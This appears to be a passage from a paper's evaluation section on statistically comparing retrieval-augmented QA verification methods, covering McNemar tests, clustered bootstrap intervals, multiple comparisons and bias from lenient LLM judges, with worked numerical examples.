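Every method answers the same questions, so any two can be compared with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. The remaining questions don't help show which method is better. If the methods were equally good, each question used in the test would be equally likely to favour either one. The test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then occur by chance.

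In the paired comparison by Huang and colleagues, PAVE fixed 23 errors and introduced one. The chance of a split at least that uneven in 24 coin tosses is:

p = 2 × (1 + 24) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.000003

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. But the test can't show whether PAVE did better because it checked the evidence or because its answers were shorter.

Total scores are often not enough for this test. Out of 1,000 PubMedQA questions, PAVE answered 21 more correctly than direct answering did. If it fixed 31 errors and introduced 10, p is about 0.001. If it fixed 71 and introduced 50, the gain is still 21 but p is about 0.07, which is weak evidence. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each question.

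Sometimes the totals alone are enough to show a statistically significant difference. In *DRNOISE*, the generic instruction raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. Even in the worst case, where the model lost all 12 of its earlier correct answers and gained 28 new ones, p would be about 0.02.

A bootstrap also estimates the size of a difference. A program draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. If a question appears at five noise ratios, the program must draw all five versions together, because they are not independent. Li and colleagues kept the two answers from each pair of evidence versions together in the same way.

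Testing three methods on four types of noise at four noise ratios produces 48 scores, and some differences between them will look large by chance. Researchers should choose the main comparison before they see the results, and repeat the runs if the model's answers vary.

### Errors by automatic judges

Large tests usually rely on a language model to mark the answers, and its mistakes can create a gain or hide one. Let p be a method's true accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

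measured accuracy = pt + (1 − p)f

Suppose two methods both have a true accuracy of 70%, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers. If the judge also accepts 10% of direct answering's wrong answers, that method scores 69.5%. If it accepts 20% of the verification method's wrong answers because quotations make them look more convincing, that method scores 72.5%. The three-point gain comes entirely from the judge accepting more wrong answers. These numbers are invented to illustrate the risk, which is greatest for methods that add citations and explanations.

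A judge's reliability on one test also doesn't carry over to another. In the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-4o did worse than SURE-RAG on the controlled examples but better on HaluBench. Even on HaluBench, SURE-RAG was right in 113 cases that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o was right in 291 that SURE-RAG got wrong. GPT-4o also reviewed 300 of the examples that Qiu and colleagues had built to contradict the evidence, and accepted 260 as valid. Without human review, it is hard to know how many of the other 40 were bad examples rather than mistakes by GPT-4o.

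The best safeguard is for people to grade a random sample of answers from each method at each noise ratio, without knowing which method produced them. A single overall agreement rate could hide that the judge is accurate on short answers but lenient on long ones. When the answer is a year or a name, simple text matching can serve as a second check, provided it accepts reasonable variants and every method must answer in the same short form.
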